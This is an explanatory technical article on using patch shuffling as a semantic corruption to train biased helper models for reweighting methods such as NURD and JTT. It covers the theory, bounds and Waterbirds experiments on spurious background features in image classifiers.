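# Semantic corruption of images as a test of where out-of-distribution gains come from

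## The question, and how shuffling patches helps to answer it

An image classifier learns from labelled photographs how to label new ones. Classifiers often pick up cues that accompany a label without defining it, such as the water behind a seabird, and they make more mistakes when those cues change. Researchers have built many training methods to reduce these mistakes, and commonly test them on pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds where such birds seldom appear. Several of these methods do well on this test. In a comparison in *Let Samples Speak* (2025), the best of the newer methods reached 91.1% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training.

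The scores alone don't explain the rise. The better classifier may have stopped using the background, or it may have gained from something incidental to the method, such as extra noise during training. Semantic corruption is a technique for telling such explanations apart. An experimenter damages images so that the object that defines the label (the bird) becomes unrecognisable while the misleading cue (the water) survives, then measures how well a model can still classify them. One simple way to do this is to cut each image into square patches and shuffle them.

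### Semantic and spurious features

The main experiments with this technique, and much of the vocabulary, come from *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls a feature semantic if it relates to the label in the same way wherever people collect the data. The shape of a cow's head is a semantic feature for the label "cow", since it is the same in a meadow and on a beach. A spurious feature, which the paper calls a nuisance, is one whose relation to the label changes between settings. Photographs of cows tend to have grass and photographs of penguins tend to have snow, but neither regularity holds outside the animals' natural habitats. Medical images have the same problem, though it is harder to see. Hospitals use different scanners, and if most of the sick patients in a dataset come from one hospital, the traces of its scanner predict the diagnosis.

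A spurious feature can be very informative. Within a single set of photographs the background may predict the label about as well as the animal does, and ordinary training has no reason to prefer one over the other. Ordinary training here means empirical risk minimisation, usually shortened to ERM. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, write its objective as

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta),$$

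where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Training searches for the parameters that make this average small. If grass helps to lower the average, the trained model will use grass.

The drawback appears only on data in which the regularity has changed. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on such test data, whose distribution differs from that of the training data.

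### The Waterbirds images

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to study the problem under controlled conditions. They used pixel-level outlines to cut birds out of one collection of photographs, then pasted them onto scenes from another. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl (such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards) "waterbird" and every other species "landbird". The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. The classifier must label each image "waterbird" or "landbird", and the experimenters decide exactly how often the background matches the label.

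In the original version, the background matches the type of bird for 95% of the training birds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on water and on land.

The main test of patch shuffling uses a harsher version from *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which splits the same images differently. In the training set, 90% of waterbirds appear on water and 90% of landbirds on land. In the test set, 90% of each type appear on the opposite background. Waterbirds and landbirds are equally common in both sets, so guessing scores 50%.

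A classifier that used only the background would score 90% on new images from the training distribution and 10% on the flipped test set. On a balanced test set it would score 50%, the same as guessing, so the flipped set reveals reliance on the background much more clearly. A classifier that used only the bird would score about the same on all three. In the 2021 experiments, a model with ordinary training scored 91% on held-out images from the training distribution and 66% on the flipped test, so it evidently used both the bird and the background. For comparison, a model trained on decorrelated data, in which the background carries no information about the label, reached 90% on the flipped test.

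*Nuisances via Negativa* recreates this set-up with 3,020 training images, 756 for validation and 800 for the test. The researchers choose settings using validation images from the training distribution, so they do not tune the method on the test distribution, where the relationship between bird and background is flipped.

### Helpers that learn the background

These methods train two models. The first is a biased model, or helper, which is used only during training and is meant to predict the label from spurious features alone. A helper that predicts from the background will do well on a gull over the sea and badly on a gull in a bamboo forest. The final classifier then trains on the original, intact images, with less weight on the examples that the helper predicts well and more on the exceptions. If the weights are right, the background carries no information about the label in the weighted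 data, and the classifier can lower its average loss only by using the bird.

Two methods of this type matter here. The first, NURD (Nuisance-Randomized Distillation), from the 2021 paper by Puli and colleagues, sets the weights from the helper's predicted probabilities. An image whose correct label gets a probability of 0.9 from the helper has one-ninth the weight of an image whose correct label gets 0.1. Matching images outnumber exceptions nine to one in the training set, so with an ideal helper the two groups have equal total weight. NURD scores each image with a helper trained on other images, a technique called cross-fitting, so that the helper cannot memorise the labels of the images it scores. The original method also has a second step, distillation, which penalises any remaining dependence on the spurious feature. Puli and colleagues show that ordinary training on the weighted data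 can serve as that step when the helper comes from a corruption of the image itself.

JTT (Just Train Twice), the method of Liu and colleagues, is cruder because it uses only whether a helper model classifies each image correctly, not how confident the helper is. It trains the helper in the ordinary way but stops before the helper fits every training image. It then trains a second model on a dataset that repeats each image the helper misclassified many times and includes every other image once. In the Waterbirds runs in *Nuisances via Negativa*, each misclassified image appears 100 times. JTT also needs a small validation set with background labels to choose the stopping point and the number of repetitions.

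The two methods' scores are not comparable. The JTT experiments use the original 95% version of Waterbirds and report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. The NURD experiments use the flipped version and report average accuracy.

Two-model schemes remain in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes one that trains a biased model, freezes it, and uses its outputs to push a second model towards the features that define the label. The purpose there is to score training examples and use the scores to select a smaller, better training set.

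All of this depends on the helper being biased. One way to ensure that is to train it with background annotations for every image, but these seldom exist. JTT avoids the annotation by assuming that an ordinary model, stopped early, will have learned mostly the background. But the model may also have learned a fair amount about birds, and its errors will then include birds that are merely hard to recognise. Giving those images extra weight distorts the relation between bird and label, which is the only one the final classifier ought to learn.

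The 2021 NURD experiments instead gave the helper only the border of each picture, the pixels outside a central square of 196 by 196. *Nuisances via Negativa* generalizes this to other ways of destroying the true content in the helper's input, so that any prediction that still beats chance must come from something else.

### How patch randomisation works

*Nuisances via Negativa* proposes patch randomisation for corrupting images of objects with a recognisable shape. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it works as follows.

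1. Choose a patch size, which is the side of a patch in pixels.
2. Cut the image into a grid of non-overlapping square patches of that size.
3. Draw a random order for the patches, without regard to what the image shows or what its label is.
4. Put the patches back into the grid in that order, and keep the original label.

The smaller the patch, the finer the scrambling:

| Patch size (pixels) | Grid | Number of patches |
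|---|---|---|
| 112 | 2 by 2 | 4 |
| 56 | 4 by 4 | 16 |
| 28 | 8 by 8 | 64 |
| 14 | 16 by 16 | 256 |
| 7 | 32 by 32 | 1,024 |

Shuffling is mild at size 112, because four quarters have only 24 possible orders, one of which is the original, and a small bird might fit whole inside one quarter. At size 7, each patch holds little more than a few feathers or a ripple. Puli and colleagues ran the correction methods with the four smaller sizes and used 112 only when they measured how much content remains after shuffling.

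Shuffling leaves the pixels inside each patch unchanged, so it preserves colour and fine texture but destroys the arrangement of the parts. This suits Waterbirds because the shape of a wing extends over several patches, whereas a patch of lake looks like lake wherever it lands. However, a small beak can fit inside one patch and survive intact. The opposite failure happens when the misleading cue has a shape of its own. If dogs often appear beside cows in the training photographs, the dog is a spurious feature, but shuffling destroys it along with the cow, so the helper has no access to the cue it was supposed to learn.

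### Which model receives the shuffled images

In the corruption-based versions of NURD and JTT, only the helper receives shuffled images. This is the most important choice in the design, and describing the technique as "training on shuffled images" hides it. The final classifier is trained and tested on intact images. Shuffling affects it only indirectly, through the weight (in NURD) or the number of copies (in JTT) assigned to each training image.

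The alternative is to include shuffled images in the classifier's own training. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* with vision transformers, a family of networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. In one experiment, they trained a classifier entirely on shuffled images with the original labels. Such a classifier learns the features that survive shuffling, which are the ones a helper is supposed to learn, and its OOD accuracy fell. In other experiments, they kept the intact images and added damaged copies as negative examples, which raised OOD accuracy. One variant gives each damaged copy a target spread evenly over all the classes, which trains the classifier not to predict a class from the surviving features.

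The claim that shuffling improves OOD accuracy is too vague to be true or false, because the effect depends on which model received the shuffled images and what that model was trained to do with them.

### Three explanations for a gain

Suppose that NURD, with a helper trained on shuffled images, classifies the flipped birds better than ordinary training does. Puli and colleagues favour the explanation that the helper lost the true content, the bird, and so predicted from the background. On this account, its probabilities separated the matching images from the exceptions, and the weights removed most of the association between background and label. This explanation can be tested. If it is correct, a helper trained on intact images should do much less good, and shuffling should measurably remove information about the bird, at least at the patch sizes for which the method works.

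Shuffling may instead have acted as a generic disturbance. Almost any damage to the helper's input will make its predictions worse and change the weights that follow from them, and a somewhat worse helper may be enough for the method to work. In that case, random noise or random cropping should work about as well as shuffling, and the loss of the bird in particular would not explain the gain.

The remaining explanation is that training removed the spurious features from what the classifier learns, so its internal representation of an image no longer includes the background. Both this and the first explanation could be true, since weights that make the background useless may well produce a classifier that doesn't encode it. But OOD accuracy can improve without removing the background from the representation. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) starts from the premise that a classifier which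 relies on a spurious cue often retains enough of the true content in its internal features to do the task properly, so researchers can correct it without retraining the part that extracts those features. If that is right, a method can raise accuracy by changing how much each feature counts towards the answer, while the background stays encoded as before.

Experiments on the helper's input can separate the first two explanations, but they give little direct evidence about the third, because the shuffled images never enter the classifier. Testing the third requires examining the classifier itself, and an obvious way is to measure its accuracy on corrupted images.

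Accuracy on corrupted images can refer to two different measurements. Retrained corrupted accuracy is the accuracy of a model both trained and tested on corrupted images, and it shows how much information about the label the model can still extract from them. Frozen corrupted accuracy is the accuracy of an already trained classifier on corrupted images, with no retraining. A fall in frozen corrupted accuracy is ambiguous because the corruption may have destroyed information the classifier needs, or the images may be unlike anything in its training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) made this argument about images with pixels removed.

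## When a corrupted image isolates the spurious features: the theory

The argument for shuffling the helper's images is that if the corruption removes only the bird, the resulting weights break only the statistical relation between the background and the label. Puli and colleagues prove a version of this. They also prove that an algorithm needs some outside knowledge of this kind, because labelled images from a single source do not determine which features are stable.

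### A family in which one relation varies

Both proofs assume that training and test data differ in a single respect. Write $y$ for the label, $z$ for the spurious feature, $x^*$ for the semantic features and $x$ for the whole image. Puli and colleagues consider a family of distributions of the form

$$p_D(y, z, x^*, x) = p(y, x^*)\; p_D(z \mid y)\; p(x \mid z, x^*).$$

Only the factor with the subscript $D$, how often each background appears with each label, changes between members of the family. The relation between label and bird, $p(y, x^*)$, stays fixed, as does the way a given bird and background combine into a picture. The Waterbirds training set and its flipped test set are two members of one such family.

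An earlier form of this family comes from *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021). The paper shows that a method should aim for the best predictor on the member where label and spurious feature are independent, written $p_\perp$ here. That predictor uses only $x^*$, its expected loss is the same on every member of the family, and no other predictor with constant loss does better. Training on $p_\perp$ is therefore enough, and weighting data from another member can imitate this. Weighting works only if every combination of label and background occurs in the training data, since it can't add waterbirds on land if there are none.

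The family also assumes that the image always reveals $x^*$ in full. A dark bird in a dark forest violates this assumption, because the background affects how much of the bird is visible. Puli and colleagues (2021) showed that when a feature mixes the label and the spurious feature, for instance as their difference plus noise, a classifier trained on perfectly decorrelated data may still use that feature. If the relation between label and background then changes, the classifier can do worse than a predictor that ignores the image. NURD's distillation step is meant to prevent this.

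### Identical data from two different worlds

Theorem 1 of *Nuisances via Negativa* covers any algorithm that receives only images and labels from one member of a family. For each such algorithm, there is a family where the ideal predictor is 90% accurate on every member but the algorithm does no better than chance on at least one.

The proof uses "images" with two coordinates, each either $-1$ or $+1$. The label is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability. One coordinate, the semantic feature, equals the label 90% of the time. The other, the spurious feature, equals the label with a probability $\rho$ that varies across the family. The semantic feature is the first coordinate in world A and the second in world B.

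Now let the training data have $\rho = 0.9$. Each coordinate equals the label 90% of the time, independently given the label, so swapping the coordinates leaves the distribution unchanged. The two worlds therefore generate the same distribution of training data, and collecting more of it doesn't help. The coordinates agree with each other in 82% of the images, and there the label is almost certain. In the other 18% they disagree, and the label matches each one half the time. The algorithm has to follow one coordinate or the other on those images, and the training data don't favor either.

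Sixteen rules can turn two binary coordinates into a binary prediction, and Puli and colleagues check them all. In world A, the only rule with accuracy above 50% at both $\rho = 0$ and $\rho = 1$ is the one that uses the first coordinate as the prediction. In world B at $\rho = 0$, the first coordinate is always the opposite of the label, so this rule has zero accuracy.

The result doesn't depend on the exact tie between the coordinates, which just simplifies the proof. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar theorem with features of unequal strength. In its example, data are pooled equally from two sources, and one feature matches the label 75% of the time and the other 85%. The 75% feature could be stable while the other matches 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other, or the 85% feature could be stable while the other matches 70% of the time in one source and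 80% in the other. The pooled data are identical in both cases.

Lin and colleagues also built both cases from images of handwritten digits. They tested the method of *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), which uses a biased model to infer each image's source. It scored 67.2% on changed data when the digit's shape was the stable feature and 17.8% when the colour was. A method given the true sources scored 66.4% and 84.7% in the same two cases. The inference method evidently has a built-in assumption that shape is the stable feature, which was true of only one dataset.

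Having several sources helps only if they differ in how the spurious feature relates to the label, so a few varied sources can be more useful than many similar ones. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove for a linear model with Gaussian noise that no amount of data identifies the stable features if this relation is the same in every source.

Methods that seem to need no extra knowledge rely on an assumption instead. JTT assumes that a briefly trained ordinary model relies on the background. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) presents a more recent method that uses no background labels at any stage. It raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 23.5 points, to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with true group labels. The method assumes that a fully trained network classifies typical images by a shared rule and fits the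 exceptions individually, so small changes to the input flip its predictions more often on the exceptions. This may well be true of Waterbirds, but the theorem implies that the method picks out the wrong images on some datasets.

Semantic corruption relies on knowledge of the object instead of such assumptions about training. For example, we know that birds have shapes and that a shape extends over many patches, which we could not have learned from the labelled images alone.

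### The definition, and a shuffle that satisfies it

Write the corrupted image as $T(x, \delta)$, where $\delta$ is the random part of the procedure, such as the order of the patches. The experimenter draws $\delta$ without regard to the image or its label. Puli and colleagues call $T$ a semantic corruption if, for every member of the family,

$$T(x, \delta) \perp x^* \mid z,$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". In words, among images with the same background, the corrupted image carries no information about the bird.

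The definition needs the words "with the same background" because most waterbirds in the training set are on water, so any corruption that preserves the water also preserves a statistical hint about the bird. Under the definition, a corrupted image may contain that hint but no further information about the bird.

The corrupted image therefore provides no information about the label beyond what the background provides. On decorrelated data, where the background doesn't predict the label either, a model retrained on corrupted images should be no more accurate than chance. Higher accuracy suggests that some of the bird survived the corruption. This check requires background labels, which are needed to construct decorrelated data.

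A blank image satisfies the definition perfectly but is useless to the helper, so a good corruption must also keep everything about the background that helps predict the label. Formally, $y \perp z \mid T(x,\delta)$ in the training data, so once the corrupted image is known, the background provides no further information about the label.

Puli and colleagues give a small example in which shuffling meets both conditions exactly. The label is 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. The spurious feature $z$ is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean $D \times y$ and variance 1, so its relation to the label depends on $D$. The "image" consists of three coordinates, all equal to $z$ except that the label decides which one has its sign reversed:

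- label 1 gives $(-z, z, z)$
- label 2 gives $(z, -z, z)$
- label 3 gives $(z, z, -z)$

The semantic feature is the position of the coordinate whose sign differs from the rest, and it always identifies the label. Finding that position requires comparing coordinates, so no single coordinate is enough.

Suppose the label is 1 and $z = 2$, so the image is $(-2, 2, 2)$. A random shuffle might turn it into $(2, -2, 2)$. The shuffle is equally likely to produce this result from any of the three labels, so the semantic feature is gone. But the coordinates add up to 2 in any order, so the shuffled image still determines $z$ completely. If $D = 1$, a helper can use this to predict the label, because given $z = 2$, label 2 has a probability of 45% and the other two have 27% each. The helper would produce the same probabilities if it received $z$ itself.

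Patches of a photograph behave like these coordinates to the extent that the bird can't be recognized from any single patch, while the lake can be recognized from every patch that shows it. A real patch can contain a beak, so the conditions hold only approximately for photographs.

### What the weights do to the data

NURD gives each training image the weight $p(y)/p(y \mid \text{helper input})$, the overall frequency of its label divided by the probability that the helper assigns to that label. An example shows why the helper's input matters so much. Suppose the two labels are equally common, the background matches the label 90% of the time, and the bird's shape matches it 85% of the time, independently given the label. The shape doesn't always match because some landbirds look like waterbirds. There are then four kinds of image, depending on whether the background and the shape each match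 the label.

| Background matches label | Shape matches label | Share of images | Weight: helper receives background | Weight: helper receives both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 76.5% | 0.556 | 0.51 |
| yes | no | 13.5% | 0.556 | 0.81 |
| no | yes | 8.5% | 5 | 1.29 |
| no | no | 1.5% | 5 | 26 |

With no weights, the best rule is to follow the background, which is right in 61% of the cases where the two cues disagree.

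A helper that receives only the background assigns probability 0.9 to the label of a matching image and 0.1 to the label of an exception. The weights are therefore $0.5/0.9 = 0.556$ and $0.5/0.1 = 5$. After weighting, images with a matching background make up 50% of the total, so the background no longer helps predict the label. Images with a matching shape still make up 85%. A classifier trained on the weighted data therefore relies on the shape and scores 85% on any member of the family.

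If the helper also receives the shape, it assigns the correct label a probability of $0.765/(0.765 + 0.015) = 0.98$ when both cues point to that label, which gives the image a weight of 0.51. When both cues are wrong, the correct label gets a probability of about 0.019 and the image gets a weight of 26. After weighting, the four shares are 39%, 11%, 11% and 39%. The background matches the label half the time, as intended, but so does the shape. The label is then independent of everything in the image, so the classifier cannot learn to predict it.

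This result holds for any helper that predicts the label as well as the whole image allows. Such a helper's weights remove every association with the label, including the one the classifier needs. Real helpers predict less well, so they usually do only part of this damage. For example, when Puli and colleagues gave NURD an uncorrupted helper, the final accuracy stayed below 70%.

A corruption can leave some of the bird intact and still be useful, at least in this example. Suppose the helper receives the background plus a degraded trace of the shape, and the trace alone would predict the label 60% of the time. After weighting, the shape matches the label in 83.5% of the data, compared with 85% when there is no trace. The figure drops to 73% if the trace predicts the label 75% of the time, and to 50% if the helper receives the full shape.

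Experiments on other images gave similar results. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) compared two helpers on coloured digits and on photographs of faces, with exceptions making up 1% of the training images. The first helper learned from labels of the spurious feature, and the second learned without them, using a loss that favours easy examples. The second helper did better on unbiased test data, so it had learned more of the true content. Its weights separated the exceptions from the other images less sharply, and the final classifier trained with it was less accurate on both datasets.

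Even correct weights make the classifier learn largely from a small sample. In the example, the exceptions are a tenth of the images but carry half of the total weight. The problem is much worse with the helper that receives both cues, where 1.5% of the images, or about 45 in a training set of 3,020, carry 39% of the weight. Makar and colleagues note that weighting alone gives estimates with high variance, and they add a penalty that pushes the classifier's internal representation to have the same distribution on both backgrounds.

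### How far off the weighted data can be

Proposition 1 turns this into a general bound. Let $p_T$ be the distribution that results from weighting the training data with a helper that receives $T(x,\delta)$, and $p_\perp$ the decorrelated distribution that the weights are supposed to produce. Then

$$\lVert p_\perp(y, x) - p_T(y, x) \rVert_1 \le m\,\epsilon.$$

The left side adds up the absolute differences between the two distributions over all combinations of label and image. It lies between 0 and 2, and half of it is the most by which any classifier's accuracy can differ between the two. On the right,

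$$\epsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_{tr}(y \mid T(x,\delta)) - p_{tr}(y \mid z)\,\big]^2, \qquad m^2 \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_{tr}(y \mid T(x,\delta))^{-2}\,\big],$$

where $p_{tr}$ is the training distribution and both averages run over decorrelated data and the random part of the corruption. So $\epsilon$ is the typical gap between the probability that the helper should assign to the label given the corrupted image and the one it would assign given the spurious feature itself. The number $m$ is large when some correct labels get very low probabilities, since weights are inversely proportional to those probabilities and small errors there become large ones. If the corruption meets both of the earlier conditions, $\epsilon$ is zero and the weighted data are exactly right.

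The proof starts by writing the difference between two weights as a difference between two inverse probabilities, $1/a - 1/b = (b-a)/(ab)$. Rewriting the average over training data as an average over decorrelated data cancels one factor in the denominator, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits what remains into $m$ and $\epsilon$.

For the bird example, one can calculate everything:

| Helper receives | $\epsilon$ | $m$ | Bound $m\epsilon$ | Actual distance |
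|---|---|---|---|---|
| background only | 0 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 |
| background and shape | 0.21 | 14.4 | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| a blank image | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

For the helper that receives both cues, the actual distance is 0.70, so a rule's accuracy on the decorrelated data and on the weighted data can differ by up to 0.35. The rule "follow the shape" reaches that limit, since it is right 85% of the time on the decorrelated data and 50% of the time on the weighted data. The bound for the same helper is 3.0, which is uninformative because the distance cannot exceed 2. With $m$ around 7, the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.28. The proposition is therefore good evidence that an ideal corruption works, but much weaker evidence about a mediocre one.

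It also assumes exact probabilities, whereas a trained helper only estimates them. Suppose a helper uses only the background and is overconfident, assigning probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 when the correct values are 0.9 and 0.1. The weights become 0.505 and 50, and exceptions make up 92% of the weighted data. The classifier would then learn the background association in reverse. This would raise its score on the flipped test, so a high score there doesn't by itself prove that the classifier has stopped using the background.

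Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* that once the gap between a helper's predicted probabilities and the true frequencies exceeds a threshold, the final classifier agrees less with the true rule as the gap grows. In their experiments, which were on text, correcting the helper's probabilities before using them improved OOD accuracy.

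### Two ways for a corruption to fail

A corruption can leave semantic features in, or it can destroy the spurious one. Either makes $\epsilon$ large, but the consequences are quite different.

If true content survives the corruption, the helper uses it, and the weights then train the classifier to ignore it. This can lower accuracy even on images like those in the training set, where ordinary training would have done well. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* uses a different method with the same requirement, that its biased model should ideally use only the spurious feature. The paper adds that on Waterbirds a model that used a mixture of spurious and true features still worked, though without any guarantee.

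If the corruption destroys the spurious feature, the helper cannot correct for it. In the extreme case, the helper predicts 50% for every image, every weight equals 1, and NURD reduces to ordinary training, with no gain or loss in robustness. Partial destruction is harder to notice. For instance, if the corruption removes the dogs beside the cows but leaves the grass, the helper may still correct for the grass but not the dogs. Shuffling would similarly scramble the misleading colours of digits if those colours depend on position.

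Some cues survive finer corruption than others. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), a classifier had to tell which large dataset an image came from, a task that depends on incidental traces like those a hospital's scanner leaves on an X-ray. Its accuracy was 82% on intact images and almost as high when patches of 16 pixels were shuffled, but shuffling individual pixels reduced it drastically. For a cue like this, it would be sensible to shuffle patches rather than individual pixels.

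Because $\epsilon$ compares the helper with $p_{tr}(y \mid z)$, finding the patch size with the smallest $\epsilon$ requires estimating this distribution, and that requires knowing the spurious feature of each training image. Anyone who knew these features could give them to the helper directly instead of corrupting the images. The helper's accuracy on the training distribution can't replace $\epsilon$, because in the two-coordinate example a helper with 90% accuracy may be using either coordinate, and by Theorem 1 the images and labels alone are not enough to tell which.

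Puli and colleagues therefore use knowledge of the object to design the corruption, and choose the patch size with the validation procedure of whichever method they are running. For JTT, that procedure uses background labels on the validation images, so the need for such labels is reduced but not removed. For NURD, it uses validation images weighted to make label and background independent. If those weights come from the same helper, its errors also affect the choice of patch size.

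Waterbirds is unusually well suited to testing the theory because researchers know the background of every image. They can build a version in which bird type and background are uncorrelated, shuffle its images at each patch size, and directly measure how much information about the bird remains.

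## The controlled experiment on bird images

Puli and colleagues tested their explanation on Waterbirds in an appendix to *Nuisances via Negativa*. They measured how much of the bird survives shuffling at each patch size, and ran NURD with a helper trained on intact images to see whether the gain would disappear. Both results suggest that shuffling has to remove some of the bird from the helper's training images, but how much it has to remove is much less clear.

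### How much of the bird survives

The researchers built decorrelated training and test sets, shuffled the patches within every image in both, and trained a model at each patch size. The model's accuracy on the shuffled test set is the retrained corrupted accuracy. Any accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing comes from information about the bird.

| Patch size (pixels) | Accuracy | Points above chance | Share of the intact-image signal |
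|---|---|---|---|
| intact image | 86% | 36 | 100% |
| 112 | 76% | 26 | 72% |
| 56 | 73% | 23 | 64% |
| 28 | 64% | 14 | 39% |
| 14 | 58% | 8 | 22% |
| 7 | 57% | 7 | 19% |

Accuracy falls with every reduction in patch size, and Puli and colleagues conclude that below size 28 a helper cannot predict the label well from the bird alone. Accuracy never falls quite to 50%, probably because even a 7-pixel patch keeps the colour of the plumage, and a white patch is more likely to come from a gull than from a woodpecker.

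The appendix gives no error bars for these figures. If the test set had 800 images, as in the main NURD experiment, sampling error alone would be about 1.7 points for an accuracy near 57%. That would make the difference between sizes 14 and 7 meaningless and the one between 112 and 56 doubtful, but the fall from 86% to 57% is far too large to be due to chance.

The maximum accuracy used for this scale is also uncertain. Puli (2024), in *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution*, gives 90% as the gold-standard accuracy for this task, four points above the intact-image figure here. With 90% as the maximum, size 56 would keep 58% of the signal instead of 64%.

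### Why a low score is not enough

A model trained on blank images would also score 50% on this measurement, so a low score can't show that the corruption preserved the background. To test that, Puli and colleagues use the original data, where the background matches the label 90% of the time. Helpers trained on those images with patches smaller than 28 reach at least 85% accuracy.

By itself, that figure is just as ambiguous, because a model can reach 86% on intact images from the bird alone. The two measurements have to be combined. Let $m$ be a helper's accuracy on images whose background matches the label, and $e$ its accuracy on the exceptions. At size 14,

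$$0.9\,m + 0.1\,e \ge 0.85, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(m + e) \le 0.58.$$

The first inequality comes from the helper's score on the original data. The second is the expectation that, on decorrelated data, the helper will do no better than a model trained on shuffled, decorrelated images. Both can hold only if $e$ is at most 0.24, so the helper gets at least three quarters of the exceptions wrong, as a model that relies on the background should.

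By contrast, an ordinary model trained on intact images scored 91% on the training distribution and 66% on the flipped test in the 2021 experiments by Puli and colleagues. These scores imply an accuracy of about 94% on matching images and 63% on exceptions.

This difference directly affects NURD's weights. With two equally common labels, an image gets a weight above 1 only if the helper gives its correct label a probability below one half, and so misclassifies it. A helper like the ordinary model would lower the weight of almost two thirds of the exceptions, which should gain weight. The size-14 helper raises the weight of at least three quarters of them.

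The calculation assumes that both measurements used similar networks and similar amounts of data. It also provides little information about large patches, because a helper with 85% accuracy at size 56 could be right on up to 58% of the exceptions, nearly as many as the ordinary model.

### NURD with an uncorrupted helper

In the other half of the test, Puli and colleagues removed the corruption. They ran the full NURD algorithm on the flipped version of Waterbirds with a helper trained in the ordinary way on intact images. The final classifier's OOD accuracy stayed below 70%, a gain of less than two points over the 68.0% from ordinary training without a helper. When the helper used shuffled images with patches smaller than 28, they report that NURD's accuracy was nearly 87%. They conclude that the corruption of semantics is "directly responsible for improving model robustness".

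The comparison changes only the helper's images, so the gain of about 17 points must come from that change. Reweighting alone can't have produced it, because the run that gives the helper intact images also reweights the data. The result also fits the theory of what the weights do when the helper receives the whole image.

But "directly responsible" attributes the whole gain to removing the bird, and shuffling also affects a helper in other ways. If the attribution is right, one might expect NURD to do better the more of the bird the shuffle destroys. The same paper contains the numbers needed to check this.

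### Accuracy at each patch size

In the NURD experiments, the helper and the final classifier are each a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, with two extra layers on top. Both start from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Puli and colleagues trained both models for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and repeated everything with 10 random seeds. For comparison, they also ran NURD with the true background label of every training image.

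The table lists these results alongside the share of the bird signal that survives. The last column places each version on a scale from ordinary training (0%) to NURD with known backgrounds (100%).

| Helper | Bird signal remaining | NURD's OOD accuracy (± standard error) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| shuffled, size 56 | 64% | 84.9% ± 1.4 | 88% |
| shuffled, size 28 | 39% | 82.5% ± 2.0 | 76% |
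| shuffled, size 14 | 22% | 86.9% ± 1.2 | 98% |
| shuffled, size 7 | 19% | 85.6% ± 1.4 | 92% |
| known backgrounds | none | 87.2% ± 1.0 | 100% |
| none (ordinary training) | – | 68.0% ± 1.9 | 0% |

Every patch size beats ordinary training by a wide margin, but among the four sizes, accuracy is only weakly related to how much of the bird remains. Size 56 already gives most of the gain, even though it leaves nearly two thirds of the signal. Reducing the size from 56 to 7 removes most of the remaining bird and adds 0.7 points, well within the error. Of the four, size 28 has the lowest accuracy, despite being in the middle of the range.

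The standard errors are too large to rank the sizes. If the runs are independent, the gap between 56 and 14 is about one standard error of the difference, and the gap between 28 and 14 is just under two. A modest trend is therefore still possible, but the results do rule out the simplest version of the claim, in which the gain is proportional to the share of the bird that the shuffle destroys. Size 56 would then give about 36% of the possible gain, or an accuracy of roughly 75%.

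An earlier version of the paper reported different numbers for the same experiment: 80.4% at size 56, 83.9% at 28, 86.0% at 14 and 82.6% at 7, with 69.2% for ordinary training. Accuracy rises as the patches shrink to 14 and then drops, as one would expect if large patches leave too much of the bird intact and very small ones begin to damage the background. This pattern is gone in the final version, mostly because accuracy at size 56 is 4.5 points higher. I would not put much weight on either pattern. In both versions, size 14 is best and all four sizes are far better than ordinary training.

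### Whether a flat curve counts against the claim

The lack of a clear trend weakens the claim but is compatible with it. The content measurement shows how much of the bird a model can extract when nothing else predicts the label. A helper trained on the original data, however, can reach 90% accuracy from the background alone. At size 56 it could learn enough about birds to score 73%, but training puts little pressure on it to do so. It may therefore use much less of the bird than the scores in the table suggest.

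This would be easy to check by testing the helper trained on the original shuffled images, without retraining, on shuffled images with decorrelated backgrounds. A helper that used only the background would score 50% on these images, so any accuracy above that would come from the bird. The paper doesn't report this accuracy for any patch size.

Even a helper that uses the surviving content may do little harm. Take the earlier example with two independent cues, but let the bird's shape match the label 86% of the time, as the intact images here suggest. Suppose the helper receives the background and a degraded version of the shape that is as predictive as the shuffled images at each patch size. After weighting, the shape matches the label in about 85% of the data at sizes 7 and 14, 83% at size 28 and 77% at size 56. The background matches it in 50% at every size. Even at size 56, the shape is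 a much better cue than the background, so a classifier with plenty of data would follow it and score 86% in all four cases.

In this example, most of the damage occurs when the trace predicts the label nearly as well as the full shape does. The shape matches the label in 67% of the weighted data if the trace alone predicts the label 80% of the time, in 57% if it does so 84% of the time, and in 50% with the full shape. Accuracy should therefore stay fairly flat across corruptions that remove most of the content from the helper's images, and collapse only when the images are close to intact.

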